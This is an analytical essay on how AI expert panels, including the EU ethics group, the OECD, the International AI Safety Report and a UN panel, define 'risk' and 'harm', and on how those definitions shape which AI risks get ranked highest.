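Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had been asked to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and chose several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. A leaked early draft of the guidelines had a section on red lines. According to Freshfields, a law firm that took part in some of the group's workshops, it listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory".

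The AI HLEG, as the group calls itself, published its official draft on 18 December 2018. The draft covers the same four subjects under the heading "critical concerns". The members admit that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these subjects raise concerns, and ask the public for comments. More than 500 arrived before the consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) page. The comments can't explain the change of heading, which happened before the consultation opened.

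The draft suggests one reason the members found prohibitions hard to write. It mentions legitimate uses or possible benefits of three of the four practices. Identifying people can help detect fraud and terrorist financing, schools and driving licence authorities already score people for limited purposes, and autonomous weapons might in some cases reduce civilian casualties. To write a ban, the members would have had to say which of these uses it covered, while in a "concern" they could describe both the danger and the benefit and leave the decision to others.

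Members who lost the argument also blamed lobbying. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. By 19 March 2019, Metzinger reported in his slides that there were no non-negotiable red lines "any more", although the guidelines still accepted that some situations might offer no ethically acceptable trade-off. Klöver and Fanta report that the final version, published on 8 April, refers to "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

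The dispute over long-term risks ended in much the same way. A subsection of the December draft named three: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and a general AI system that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. AI HLEG justified including them on the grounds that the probability might be very low but the harm could be very high. It added in a footnote that nobody can compute the probability of such rare events by scientific methods. A reader who defines risk as a combination of probability and severity could object that the members were missing the probability. The members also disclosed that the subsection was "highly controversial" among them.

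The final guidelines kept only a footnote, which records that some members thought these developments could be long-term risks and that many others considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in, but do not give Dignum's or Floridi's side. If that report is correct, the division was not between industry and ethics, since two of the strongest objectors worked on ethics. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought the group should not ignore them. The mathematician Olle Häggström helped him draft text towards the end of the work, but Häggström (2019) acknowledges in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of it survived.

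People close to the group judged the result differently. Smuha describes the guidelines as a comprehensive framework and part of "a continuous journey" towards suitable rules. Metzinger called them "deliberately vague" in an op-ed excerpted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* page. He thought the central phrase, "trustworthy AI", was nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, but he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject and an excellent first step. His main fear was "ethics washing", in which companies or governments prolong an ethical debate to delay binding rules. Most of the available accounts of the negotiations come from critics of the outcome. Without minutes or the industry members' reasons, it is hard to say how much of the change was due to pressure and how much to honest doubt.

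Binding rules followed despite the soft wording. The AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring, restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not apply to military systems. On three of the four subjects, legislators wrote at least part of the rule that the experts had not agreed on, and they had to specify the exceptions.

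### Incidents, hazards and a transatlantic word list

The OECD's expert group on AI incidents had the narrower problem of deciding what counts as an incident. Governments wanted to report incidents in a common format, but some people counted only harm that had happened, while others also counted near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses a separate term for each case. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

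Under the OECD's definitions, the painkiller chatbot's advice to take a dangerous dose is a hazard if the user ignores it, and becomes an incident if she takes the dose and damages her liver. The OECD listed kinds of harm rather than writing one general definition: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A biased rejection that breaks equality law is therefore an incident even if the applicant never finds out. The list resembles the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which should make it easier for European governments to use the same records for the OECD's framework and the Act.

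The word "plausibly" is a weakness in these definitions because governments can interpret it differently. The chatbot in the earlier example gave 1,000 dangerous answers a month, and users acted on 100 of them. One government might record all 1,000 answers as hazards, and another only those that reached a patient without a doctor nearby. Their totals would differ even though the chatbot was equally dangerous in both countries. The OECD published the definitions and the reasoning behind them, but not a record of which governments or experts preferred which wording.

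The EU and the United States produced a wider list of AI terms through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. The first edition, in May 2023, defined 65 terms, and a second followed in April 2024 after comments from outside experts. The drafters relied heavily on existing definitions from standards and official documents, which is quick and gives each side wording it already knows.

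But the list could not change the documents it drew on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, published in January 2023, follows ISO 31000 in allowing the consequences of AI to be positive or negative, unlike the AI Act. An American company that sells a hiring model in Europe still has to use the Act's definition there. The list does help officials notice during a negotiation that they are using a word differently. The two governments published the agreed terms but not the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't easily tell which words were disputed.

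### Comparing the techniques

| Technique | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definition for everyone | "Risk" in the IPCC | Readers can compare findings | Authors must translate studies that use the word differently |
| Several definitions side by side | "Risk" in the Society for Risk Analysis glossary | No discipline has to give up its own usage | Two people can cite the same glossary and mean different things |
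| Borrowing from a standard or law | The EU–US terminology; the EU Code of Practice | Saves time and fits existing duties | Any ambiguity in the original comes with it |
| A note that others differ | "Systemic risk" in the International AI Safety Report | Warns readers about a likely confusion | Readers must do the conversion themselves |
| No definition | The first risk analysis committee; "harm" in the Safety Report's glossary | Work can start at once | The disagreement returns when someone has to count |

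The IPCC combined these techniques. It chose one definition of "risk", noted that finance uses another, and gave the physical scientists a new term for the idea they could no longer call "risk". The OECD did something similar to this last step when it separated incidents from hazards. Introducing a new term is probably the most useful technique for AI panels, because people who disagree about what a word should mean will often accept losing it if they have another term for their idea.

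New terms also take effort for readers to learn, and a panel that invented a word for each discipline's idea of harm would have to explain them all. It makes more sense to save that effort for words that will affect a number, a legal duty or a place on a list.

Borrowing a definition works best when it was written for the same purpose, so a panel that is free to choose should check what the definition was for. The Code of Practice had to use the Act's definition of systemic risk, so its drafting also took on the argument about the phrase "specific to".

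### When loose wording helps

Risk analysis continued after the committee gave up on defining risk. People can often work together without agreeing on what their shared terms mean. The best-known explanation of how they do this comes from a 1989 paper by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer. They studied the early years of a zoology museum at Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. These groups wanted different things from the museum. For example, a trapper wanted to be paid for an animal, while a biologist wanted to know exactly where it had lived.

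Star and Griesemer called the things that connected the amateur collectors and the biologists "boundary objects". A boundary object is loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. One example was the map of California. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological zones. Both kept the outline of California, so a collector could report where he had found an animal and a biologist could place it in a zone without their having to agree on which map was right.

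"Risk" can serve as a boundary object on an AI panel. An engineer can use it for a failure rate, a lawyer for a possible breach of rights and a social scientist for a burden that falls on one group, and all three can contribute to a chapter on the risks of hiring software. A boundary object differs from a vague phrase because each of its separate meanings is fairly precise. If nobody can say what would count as a "critical concern" or what should follow from one, using the phrase may help a panel publish a document, but it doesn't help anyone do their part of the work.

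The idea also helps to explain why "red lines" failed. Everyone in the EU group understood that a red line meant a ban, so an engineer and a philosopher could not interpret the term differently. The members disagreed about whether to recommend bans, and no wording could have satisfied both sides. They were able to publish a joint text that replaced "red lines" with "critical concerns" only because the side that wanted bans gave up the recommendation.

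Insisting on strict definitions would also have had drawbacks. If the Society for Risk Analysis had refused to hold meetings until its committee agreed, it would have lost at least four years. An AI panel may have a year to write about systems that change within months, so a long argument over "harm" could leave its report out of date when it is published. Loose wording also keeps people involved. A philosopher who has to accept at the first meeting that only physical injury is harm may stop attending.

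If panel members define harm differently, this causes problems later, when they have to rank risks. Suppose that nine members agree on a list of "serious harms" from AI that includes chatbot overdoses and biased hiring, and then vote on which comes first. The overdoses win five to four, because five members take harm to mean injury, while the other four take it to mean the violation of a right and choose biased hiring. If one of the five is replaced by a lawyer who shares the second definition, biased hiring wins, although nobody has learned anything new about either risk. A reader would probably assume that the ranking was based on evidence, when it depended partly on the members' professions.

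A panel can avoid some of this by using a loose definition to collect risks and a stricter one to compare them. It might list everything that any discipline considers a harm, then ask members to rate injuries, violations of rights and economic losses separately. The ratings would show whether members disagree about how often a chatbot causes overdoses or about how much a violation of rights matters. The panel would still have to decide how to weigh the three kinds of harm against each other, but readers could see the weights.

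The EU group's final guidelines left that decision to whoever builds or uses the system. If a hospital's chatbot gives safer advice when it collects more of a patient's medical history, the hospital has to weigh safety against the patient's privacy and write down its reasons. Another hospital using the same guidelines and chatbot could reach the opposite conclusion and document it just as carefully.

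## How a narrower scope changed the International AI Safety Report's list of risks

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope after one edition. The first edition (Bengio, 2025), which Bengio produced with nearly 100 other experts, gave 13 risks a section each. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, gave sections to only eight. A panel's scope statement can matter more than any entry in a glossary, because members never compare risks outside the scope with other risks.

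| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
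| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No section |
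| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

Six subjects lost their sections and one gained a section. The "R&D divide" is the gap between regions in AI research and development, which results from unequal access to computing power, talent and money. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had their own section in the 2025 chapter on risks and moved to the chapter on risk management.

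Malicious use fills about 26 pages in both editions, but its share of the total pages for the sections in the table rose from 30% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. The share for systemic risks fell from 45% to 24%. Malfunctions stayed at about a quarter, even though the category no longer included bias in 2026.

### The reasons for the change

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that the new focus on "emerging risks" followed "extensive consultation", but he did not say who took part or what they advised. He thought careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and he wanted the report to complement other work, including the UN scientific panel's.

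In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues explain the point about uncertainty with what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before it has enough evidence may adopt a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where scientists know least, so Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on those areas. Bengio had used a similar argument in 2025 to limit the first edition to general-purpose AI, whose risks researchers had studied less than those of other AI. In the 2026 edition, he and his colleagues use the same reasoning to narrow the scope within general-purpose AI.

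Uncertainty doesn't explain the whole list, though it is a good reason to study loss of control. Bengio and colleagues kept the section on harm from AI-generated media, even though they describe the evidence on it as robust. They dropped the section on environmental damage, but the United Nations panel reports that there is no standard way yet to measure AI's use of energy and water across its full life cycle.

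Leaving subjects to the UN panel was also somewhat risky. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in the same month that the 2026 Safety Report came out, so the report's writers could read the panel's mandate but could not know what the members would choose to cover. The panel published nothing on these subjects until July.

According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote doesn't mention the R&D divide or market concentration, so a reader would have to compare the two contents pages to discover that those sections were also dropped.

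In a foreword to the 2026 report, Ashwini Vaishnaw raised subjects related to these two. Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which hosted the summit where the report was presented, wrote that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and he called fair access to computing power and data essential. He also listed "concentration of power" among the subjects the edition reviews, although the edition has no section on it. He did not object to the narrower scope. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate, but they mention no disagreement about what to leave out.

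Changes in the writing team don't offer a simple explanation either. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the study of failed AI projects such as the Texas cancer tool, was in the 2025 writing group but not the 2026 one. But Shalaleh Rismani, who helped devise the five types of sociotechnical harm, joined in 2026 as a core writer, which counts against the idea that the team dropped bias because nobody on it cared about the subject.

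### Whether labour-market effects are "emerging"

If emerging risks are those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, readers should be able to work out the list from that definition. Labour market risks are a good test because the report still has a section on them.

There is a reasonable case that job losses fit the narrower scope, because new AI capabilities could cause them. Suppose today's models can fill in a simple tax return, and next year's can handle the accounts of a medium-sized company. That new capability would threaten accountants' jobs. Bengio and colleagues expect general-purpose AI to automate a wide range of mental work, and economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses.

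The early evidence on jobs fits the narrower scope less well. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. A cheap model from a year or two ago can already write a product description, so a young copywriter could lose work even if the best models stopped improving. The United Nations panel cites a study in which employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers only young workers, but the panel takes it as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, which would make capabilities only part of the cause.

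In the glossary, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Labour-market effects are one of their two systemic risks, so they can count as emerging only if a risk can arise indirectly at the frontier of capabilities.

If indirect causes count, though, some of the subjects that lost their sections qualify too. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so market concentration is closely linked to frontier AI. The electricity that the largest training runs consume is closely linked to it as well. Privacy may also qualify. In 2025, Bengio warned that general-purpose AI can infer people's personal attributes faster and more cheaply than a human investigator, which could help a stalker.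 A more capable model would presumably do this better.

The one new section, on human autonomy, raises much the same difficulty as the labour market, because its risks don't depend on the most advanced models. Part of it concerns "AI companion" apps, which simulate personal relationships and have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. An app can keep a lonely person talking for hours without using the most capable model. Another part concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it properly, which can happen as easily with an old system as with a new one.

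The definition of "emerging risks" doesn't determine which risks are on the list, so the International AI Safety Report must have relied on judgement about which subjects were most useful to cover. That is reasonable, since every panel has to choose. But the term suggests that each subject was included or left out according to the definition, and readers may wrongly conclude that environmental damage and market concentration have little to do with the most advanced AI.

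### What changed in the glossary

The narrower scope does not explain why the 2026 glossary has no entry for "harm", since the 2025 glossary had none either. The 2025 definition of safety also left out systemic risks, covering only harmful outputs, misuse and malfunctions. Six of the list's 13 sections dealt with systemic risks in 2025, but only two of its eight did in 2026, so the shorter list fits the definition better.

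Both editions define a "hazard" as any event or activity that could cause harm, but their examples of harm differ. In 2025, Bengio listed "loss of life, injury, social disruption, or environmental damage". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept only loss of life and injury.

These are only examples, so an oil spill would still be a hazard under the 2026 wording. But the change probably matters a little, because the glossary never defines harm and the examples are the best guide to what the word covers. A lawyer arguing that the social disruption caused by a wave of fake news reports was a harm could cite the 2025 examples, but not the 2026 ones. An editor may simply have wanted a shorter sentence, since "social disruption" was cut too, even though labour-market disruption is still on the list of risks. The loss of "environmental damage" may therefore have nothing to do with the loss of the environment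 section.

The new definition of marginal risk could have a larger effect. The 2025 report defined it as the risk a model adds compared with "a relevant baseline", and gave existing non-AI technology as an example. The 2026 definition compares the model with existing AI models as well as other technologies. Suppose that one novice in 100 could make a certain toxin using textbooks and the web, five in 100 could with existing chatbots, and six in 100 could with a new model. The new model adds five successes per 100 novices compared with textbooks and the web, but only one compared with existing chatbots. The 2025 definition allowed either calculation, while the 2026 definition requires the second.

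The definition of "systemic risks" changed along with the list. In 2025, Bengio described them as broader societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems", and his examples included privacy infringements and environmental harms. The 2026 definition requires a change in human behaviour, organisational practices or societal structures. A data centre that drains a town's water supply harms the town without clearly changing any of these. If the report had kept its environment section, it would have needed a new category or a looser definition.

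The 2026 report removed many glossary entries along with the sections that used them. It no longer defines bias, discrimination, fairness, market concentration or "ghost work", the hidden labour of people such as the Kenyan workers who processed OpenAI's training data. It still defines privacy and copyright. The new entries include automation bias, sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users) and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's method of looking for hazards in a whole system.

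Another new entry, "passive loss of control", describes people relying on AI so heavily that human control weakens. For example, a country's courts, banks and hospitals might all follow AI advice that their staff have stopped checking. Every system could be working as its developers and users intended, so nothing would have malfunctioned by the glossary's definition. The cause is a change in how organisations behave, which makes this a systemic risk, but the contents page lists loss of control under malfunctions.

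### Left out is not the same as ranked low

The writers may still consider a risk important even if it no longer has its own section. The 2026 edition does not rank risks, and the main challenge it identifies in its conclusion is uncertainty about where AI is heading, not any single danger. Bengio and colleagues explain that they dropped bias because of the edition's focus, and they don't cite new evidence that biased systems do less harm than people thought. In 2025, Bengio listed biased outputs, deepfakes and scams among the harms that general-purpose AI was already causing.

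A subject without its own section can still appear elsewhere in the report. In the 2026 chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues note that current systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. They present this as a limitation of the technology, though it is close to what Shelby and colleagues call a quality-of-service harm.

The scope statement makes clear that the 2026 report left some risks out rather than ranking them low, but many people will read only the headings. Suppose a hospital manager uses the 2026 contents page as a checklist when she buys a chatbot. She will ask how often it makes mistakes and whether criminals could attack it. She may not ask whether it gives worse answers to some groups of patients or where their data goes, because only the 2025 contents page has headings that would prompt those questions.

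### What the UN panel took up

The United Nations panel, by contrast, has a mandate to document scientific evidence, agreement and disagreement about AI, including its benefits. Its members promise a "balanced" analysis, by which they mean weighing the evidence without leaning towards optimism or pessimism, not giving equal space to good and bad news. For example, they report that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, helped to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They treat this as both an opportunity and a risk, because the same skill helps both those who want to repair software and those who want to break into it.

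The panel sorts its findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Some risks appear under more than one of these headings. Under security, the panel lists bias with deception and loss of control as alignment failures, because it counts any divergence from human goals and values as one. Under human rights, it treats bias as a cause of discrimination, which is illegal in most countries. A hiring model that rejects qualified women would belong under both headings, and someone who read about only one might think of retraining the model but not of compensating the women, or the reverse.

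The panel's treatment of rights is much closer to the lawyers' idea of harm than anything in the Safety Report's glossary. The panel discusses privacy, non-discrimination and children's rights, and cites human rights treaties. It reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It recommends that developers and governments assess an AI system's effects on human rights at every stage of its life. As a practical basis for these assessments, it points to more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities.

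The panel covers five of the six subjects that lost their sections in the Safety Report, most thoroughly the R&D divide and market concentration. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. At several points in the supply chain for advanced AI, one company holds at least 80% of the world market, as Nvidia does in AI chip design. The panel worries that such companies can charge high prices, gain political power and leave whole countries dependent on them. It pays less attention to the other risk in the 2025 section's title, that many services would fail at once if a single provider did.

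The panel covers privacy in fair detail, mainly as a problem of mass surveillance and of chatbots that collect intimate information from lonely users. It discusses bias in several places but gives few measurements of it outside the discussion of languages. It lists the main environmental effects, from carbon emissions to electronic waste, without estimating their size. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had about 11 pages on the environment.

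The panel mentions copyright only briefly, as a legal question that data centre investors want answered and as an area of law not designed for models that change every week. The 2025 Safety Report has a section that covers companies using authors' books without permission, but the 2026 edition and the UN report do not.

The UN report leaves out some risks partly for lack of space. Its main text is 39 pages, about the length of the six dropped sections alone, and it also covers farming, schools, jobs and cyberattacks. The members say they chose only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but they don't explain how they decided what was pressing. This makes an omission harder to interpret than in the Safety Report, where the scope statement gives another reason for it. The panel may have thought copyright less urgent than child safety, or it may have run out of time.

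The two reports also overlap a good deal, as both cover cyberattacks, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which should make it easier to divide the work in future, although he has to persuade the panel's 39 other members. One of them, Hoda Heidari, helped write the 2025 Safety Report.

Where the reports agree, their assessments may not be independent, because the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report as its source for the idea of the evidence dilemma and for its description of alignment failures. If the Safety Report is wrong on either point, the panel may have repeated the mistake.

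The panel can fill some of the remaining gaps before its next annual report, because its mandate lets it publish short briefs on particular subjects. The subjects it has suggested so far include the environment, child safety, and whether existing AI rules work in practice, but not copyright.

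## Whether the definition decides the ranking

A panel's definitions can affect its priorities by excluding a subject from the report. They can also change how the remaining risks are ranked, even if nobody disputes the facts.

Suppose a panel has to rank three AI risks for the coming year, and every member accepts these invented figures:

| Risk | Probability | People affected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
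| Biased hiring tools | 0.9 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Hospital cyberattack | 0.2 | 50,000 | 100 |
| Engineered outbreak | 0.001 | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |

Panel members still have to decide what makes one risk bigger than another. An engineer might multiply each event's probability by the number of deaths, and a social scientist might multiply it by the number of people affected. A lawyer used to California's 50-person threshold might ask how likely each event is to kill more than 50 people.

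| Measure | Hiring tools | Cyberattack | Outbreak | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0 | 20 | 100 | Outbreak |
| Expected people affected | 180,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Hiring tools |
| Probability of more than 50 deaths | 0 | 0.2 | 0.001 | Cyberattack |

The panel could combine deaths and people affected in one score by deciding how many people affected count as much as one death. If this weight is above 1,750, the outbreak comes first, and if it is below, the hiring tools do. No weight puts the cyberattack first. It leads only under a threshold that treats 100,000 deaths as no worse than 51. A threshold is therefore a more drastic choice than a weight, although it looks simpler.

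Even counting "people affected" involves a decision about how to weigh harms, because a rejected applicant, a patient whose operation is late and a person with a dangerous infection each count as one.

### Disguised rankings, divided labour or different beliefs

People who study these disputes explain them in three ways. One view is that choosing a definition amounts to choosing a ranking. No measure is neutral, because someone has to decide what counts and how to add it up, and evidence can't settle either question. The choice looks technical, so the people who lose by it may never notice. A company that sells hiring software could accept every figure in the first table and still move its product down the ranking by proposing that the panel count only deaths.

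Defenders of narrow definitions answer that these only divide work between bodies. A coastguard leaves house fires to the fire service because it is equipped for rescues at sea, not because it thinks shipwrecks are worse. Similarly, an institute that can test whether a model helps people make weapons may have nothing useful to offer a woman whom an employer has unfairly rejected. On this view, nobody has to rank all AI risks against each other. The EU Code of Practice leaves discrimination mainly to other laws partly for this reason, and the UN panel has since taken up most of the subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped.

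The third view is that experts rank risks differently because they believe different things about the world. Everyone on the panel thinks 100,000 deaths matter. But if one member puts the chance of an outbreak at one in 1,000 and another at one in four, changing the definitions won't narrow or widen the gap between their estimates.

The invented figures show when this last view is right. Keep everything else fixed and change only the probability of the outbreak:

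| Probability of the outbreak | Most expected deaths | Most people affected | Most likely to kill over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0002 | Cyberattack | Hiring tools | Cyberattack |
| 0.0002 to 0.036 | Outbreak | Hiring tools | Cyberattack |
| 0.036 to 0.2 | Outbreak | Outbreak | Cyberattack |
| Above 0.2 | Outbreak | Outbreak | Outbreak |

A panel that put the probability above 0.2 would not need to agree on a definition, because the outbreak would rank first on every measure. The choice of measure matters most in the second row, where the catastrophe is unlikely but not negligible. Many of the most serious disputes about AI concern risks that experts place in that range, which is wide enough to include estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

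The division-of-labour view depends, as with the frontier laws, on whether another body covers the risks that a definition leaves out. If none does, leaving a risk out has the same effect as ranking it last. Even if one does, the two bodies may share a budget, and whoever divides it then has to rank the risks.

### Energy technologies and coal mines

Risk analysts argued about whether the definition of risk decides the ranking of energy technologies long before they had the same argument about AI. In *Defining Risk* (1984), Fischhoff, Hope and Watson called defining risk a political act, because a definition expresses how much its writers care about one bad consequence compared with another. They applied several definitions to six competing energy technologies and found that the choice of definition affected which ones looked riskier.

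Fischhoff and colleagues still thought that managing risk successfully requires an explicit and accepted definition, but that the right one can change with the decision, the technologies under comparison and the person who has to decide. They proposed a framework for dealing with the value choices systematically. For the AI panel, that might mean publishing the figure of 1,750 and asking each member whether the true number is higher or lower. The members would then argue about how bad an unfair rejection is, which is what they disagree about.

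The energy example shows that the choice of definition can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens on real panels, where one technology or risk may rank worst on every proposed measure.

Choosing a measure can be difficult even when everyone agrees to count only deaths. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal mined fell sharply, while accidental deaths per mine employee rose slightly. Both can happen if each miner produces more coal. Suppose 10,000 miners dig ten million tons in a year and 20 of them die. Later, with better machines, the same number of miners dig 20 million tons in a year and 21 die. Deaths per ton have fallen by nearly half, but each miner's chance of dying has risen by 5%. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal has a reason to prefer measuring deaths per ton, while a miner has a reason to prefer deaths per employee.

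The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed", and that whoever controls the definition of risk "controls the rational solution to the problem at hand". One definition will make a particular option look safest or most cost-effective, and adding qualitative features of the risk to the definition will probably change the order. He called defining risk "an exercise in power". In *The Risk Game*, he compared it to a game whose rules people have to negotiate, and contrasted this with the traditional view that risk is an objective function of probability and harm.

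Slovic's word "controls" is too strong. Someone who defines risk as the number of people affected can put the outbreak first only if they also believe its probability is above 3.6%. And if the panel publishes its probabilities and consequences, anyone who dislikes its definition can recalculate the ranking with a different one. Slovic's claim is most accurate when readers see only the final ranking. Many do, because a list of the top five risks is much easier to report than the table behind it.

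How a panel groups hazards also affects its ranking. Researchers who study chlorine pollution make a large part of their decision before measuring anything, when they choose whether to look at a narrow class of chemicals such as dioxins or at the thousands of chemicals that combine chlorine with carbon. Evidence of harm from dioxins raises concern about a few products, but if the researchers treat chlorine itself as the hazard, that concern extends to a whole industry.

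### One panel's answers in several orders

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what the others said and why. This one had 272 participants from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

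The researchers took 24 types of risk from a database run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and showed every participant the same definition of each. Participants rated only the types they had relevant knowledge of. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario:

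| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. It ties for first on average severity, but three of the other four risks in the top five have a higher chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment isn't in the top five, but its chance of catastrophe is about 17%, well above the figure for false information. Average severity includes moderate harms, which a ranking by chance of catastrophe ignores.

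The same experts, answering the same questions, produced two different lists of the top risks, so readers can accept all of the experts' judgements and still disagree about the ranking. Someone who takes AI safety in the narrow sense would use the chance of catastrophe and put misalignment above false information, while someone who takes it in the broad sense could use the average and reverse that order.

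The pragmatic scenario gives a third list, in which five risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Two of them (environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) are not in the table. A government might reasonably want to know either what could happen if it does nothing more or what might remain after a sensible effort. But Saeri and colleagues described that effort only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

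The estimates are too close together for much confidence in the exact order. The 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for false information is 8.9% to 18.1%. The raters also differed from risk to risk. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 71 in false information and only 34 in environmental harm. Part of any difference between the estimates for two risks may therefore reflect who rated them.

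Each expert also chose from the full list the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may seem more vivid to people outside the field, or that experts cared about harms the severity scale didn't capture. The second explanation would support the view that definitions implicitly rank risks, but the study design can't distinguish between the two.

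The way the list groups risks may also have decided which one ranked first. It has separate entries for disinformation campaigns, which 22.1% of experts chose, and for the loss of a shared sense of reality, which 21.6% chose. A single entry covering both would have ranked above the entry for weapons and cyberattacks, unless more than three-quarters of the experts who chose one also chose the other. This assumes that everyone who chose either entry would have chosen the combined one. Splitting weapons and cyberattacks into two entries would presumably have given each a lower score than they received together.

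Some of the 24 also overlap. Saeri and colleagues say an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics is more a cause of harm than a harm itself. A panel that first sorted its list into hazards and harms, as engineers recommend, would probably not rank a race between companies against the accidents it might cause.

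### What counted as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues adapted two existing scales into one so that they could compare 24 very different risks. The combined scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, discrimination, privacy and democratic norms. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something less tangible such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

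Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion implies $100,000 per death. The thresholds in California's law are 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, which implies $20 million per person. Neither set of drafters was trying to price a life, but a risk that mainly costs money will look far more serious on the first scale than on the second. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and they think authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

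After the pilot, they also raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year and they wanted to match other research on global catastrophes. The change was sensible, since a scale isn't much use if it records a catastrophe every year. But it shows that the answer depended partly on where they set the threshold. The change also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own.

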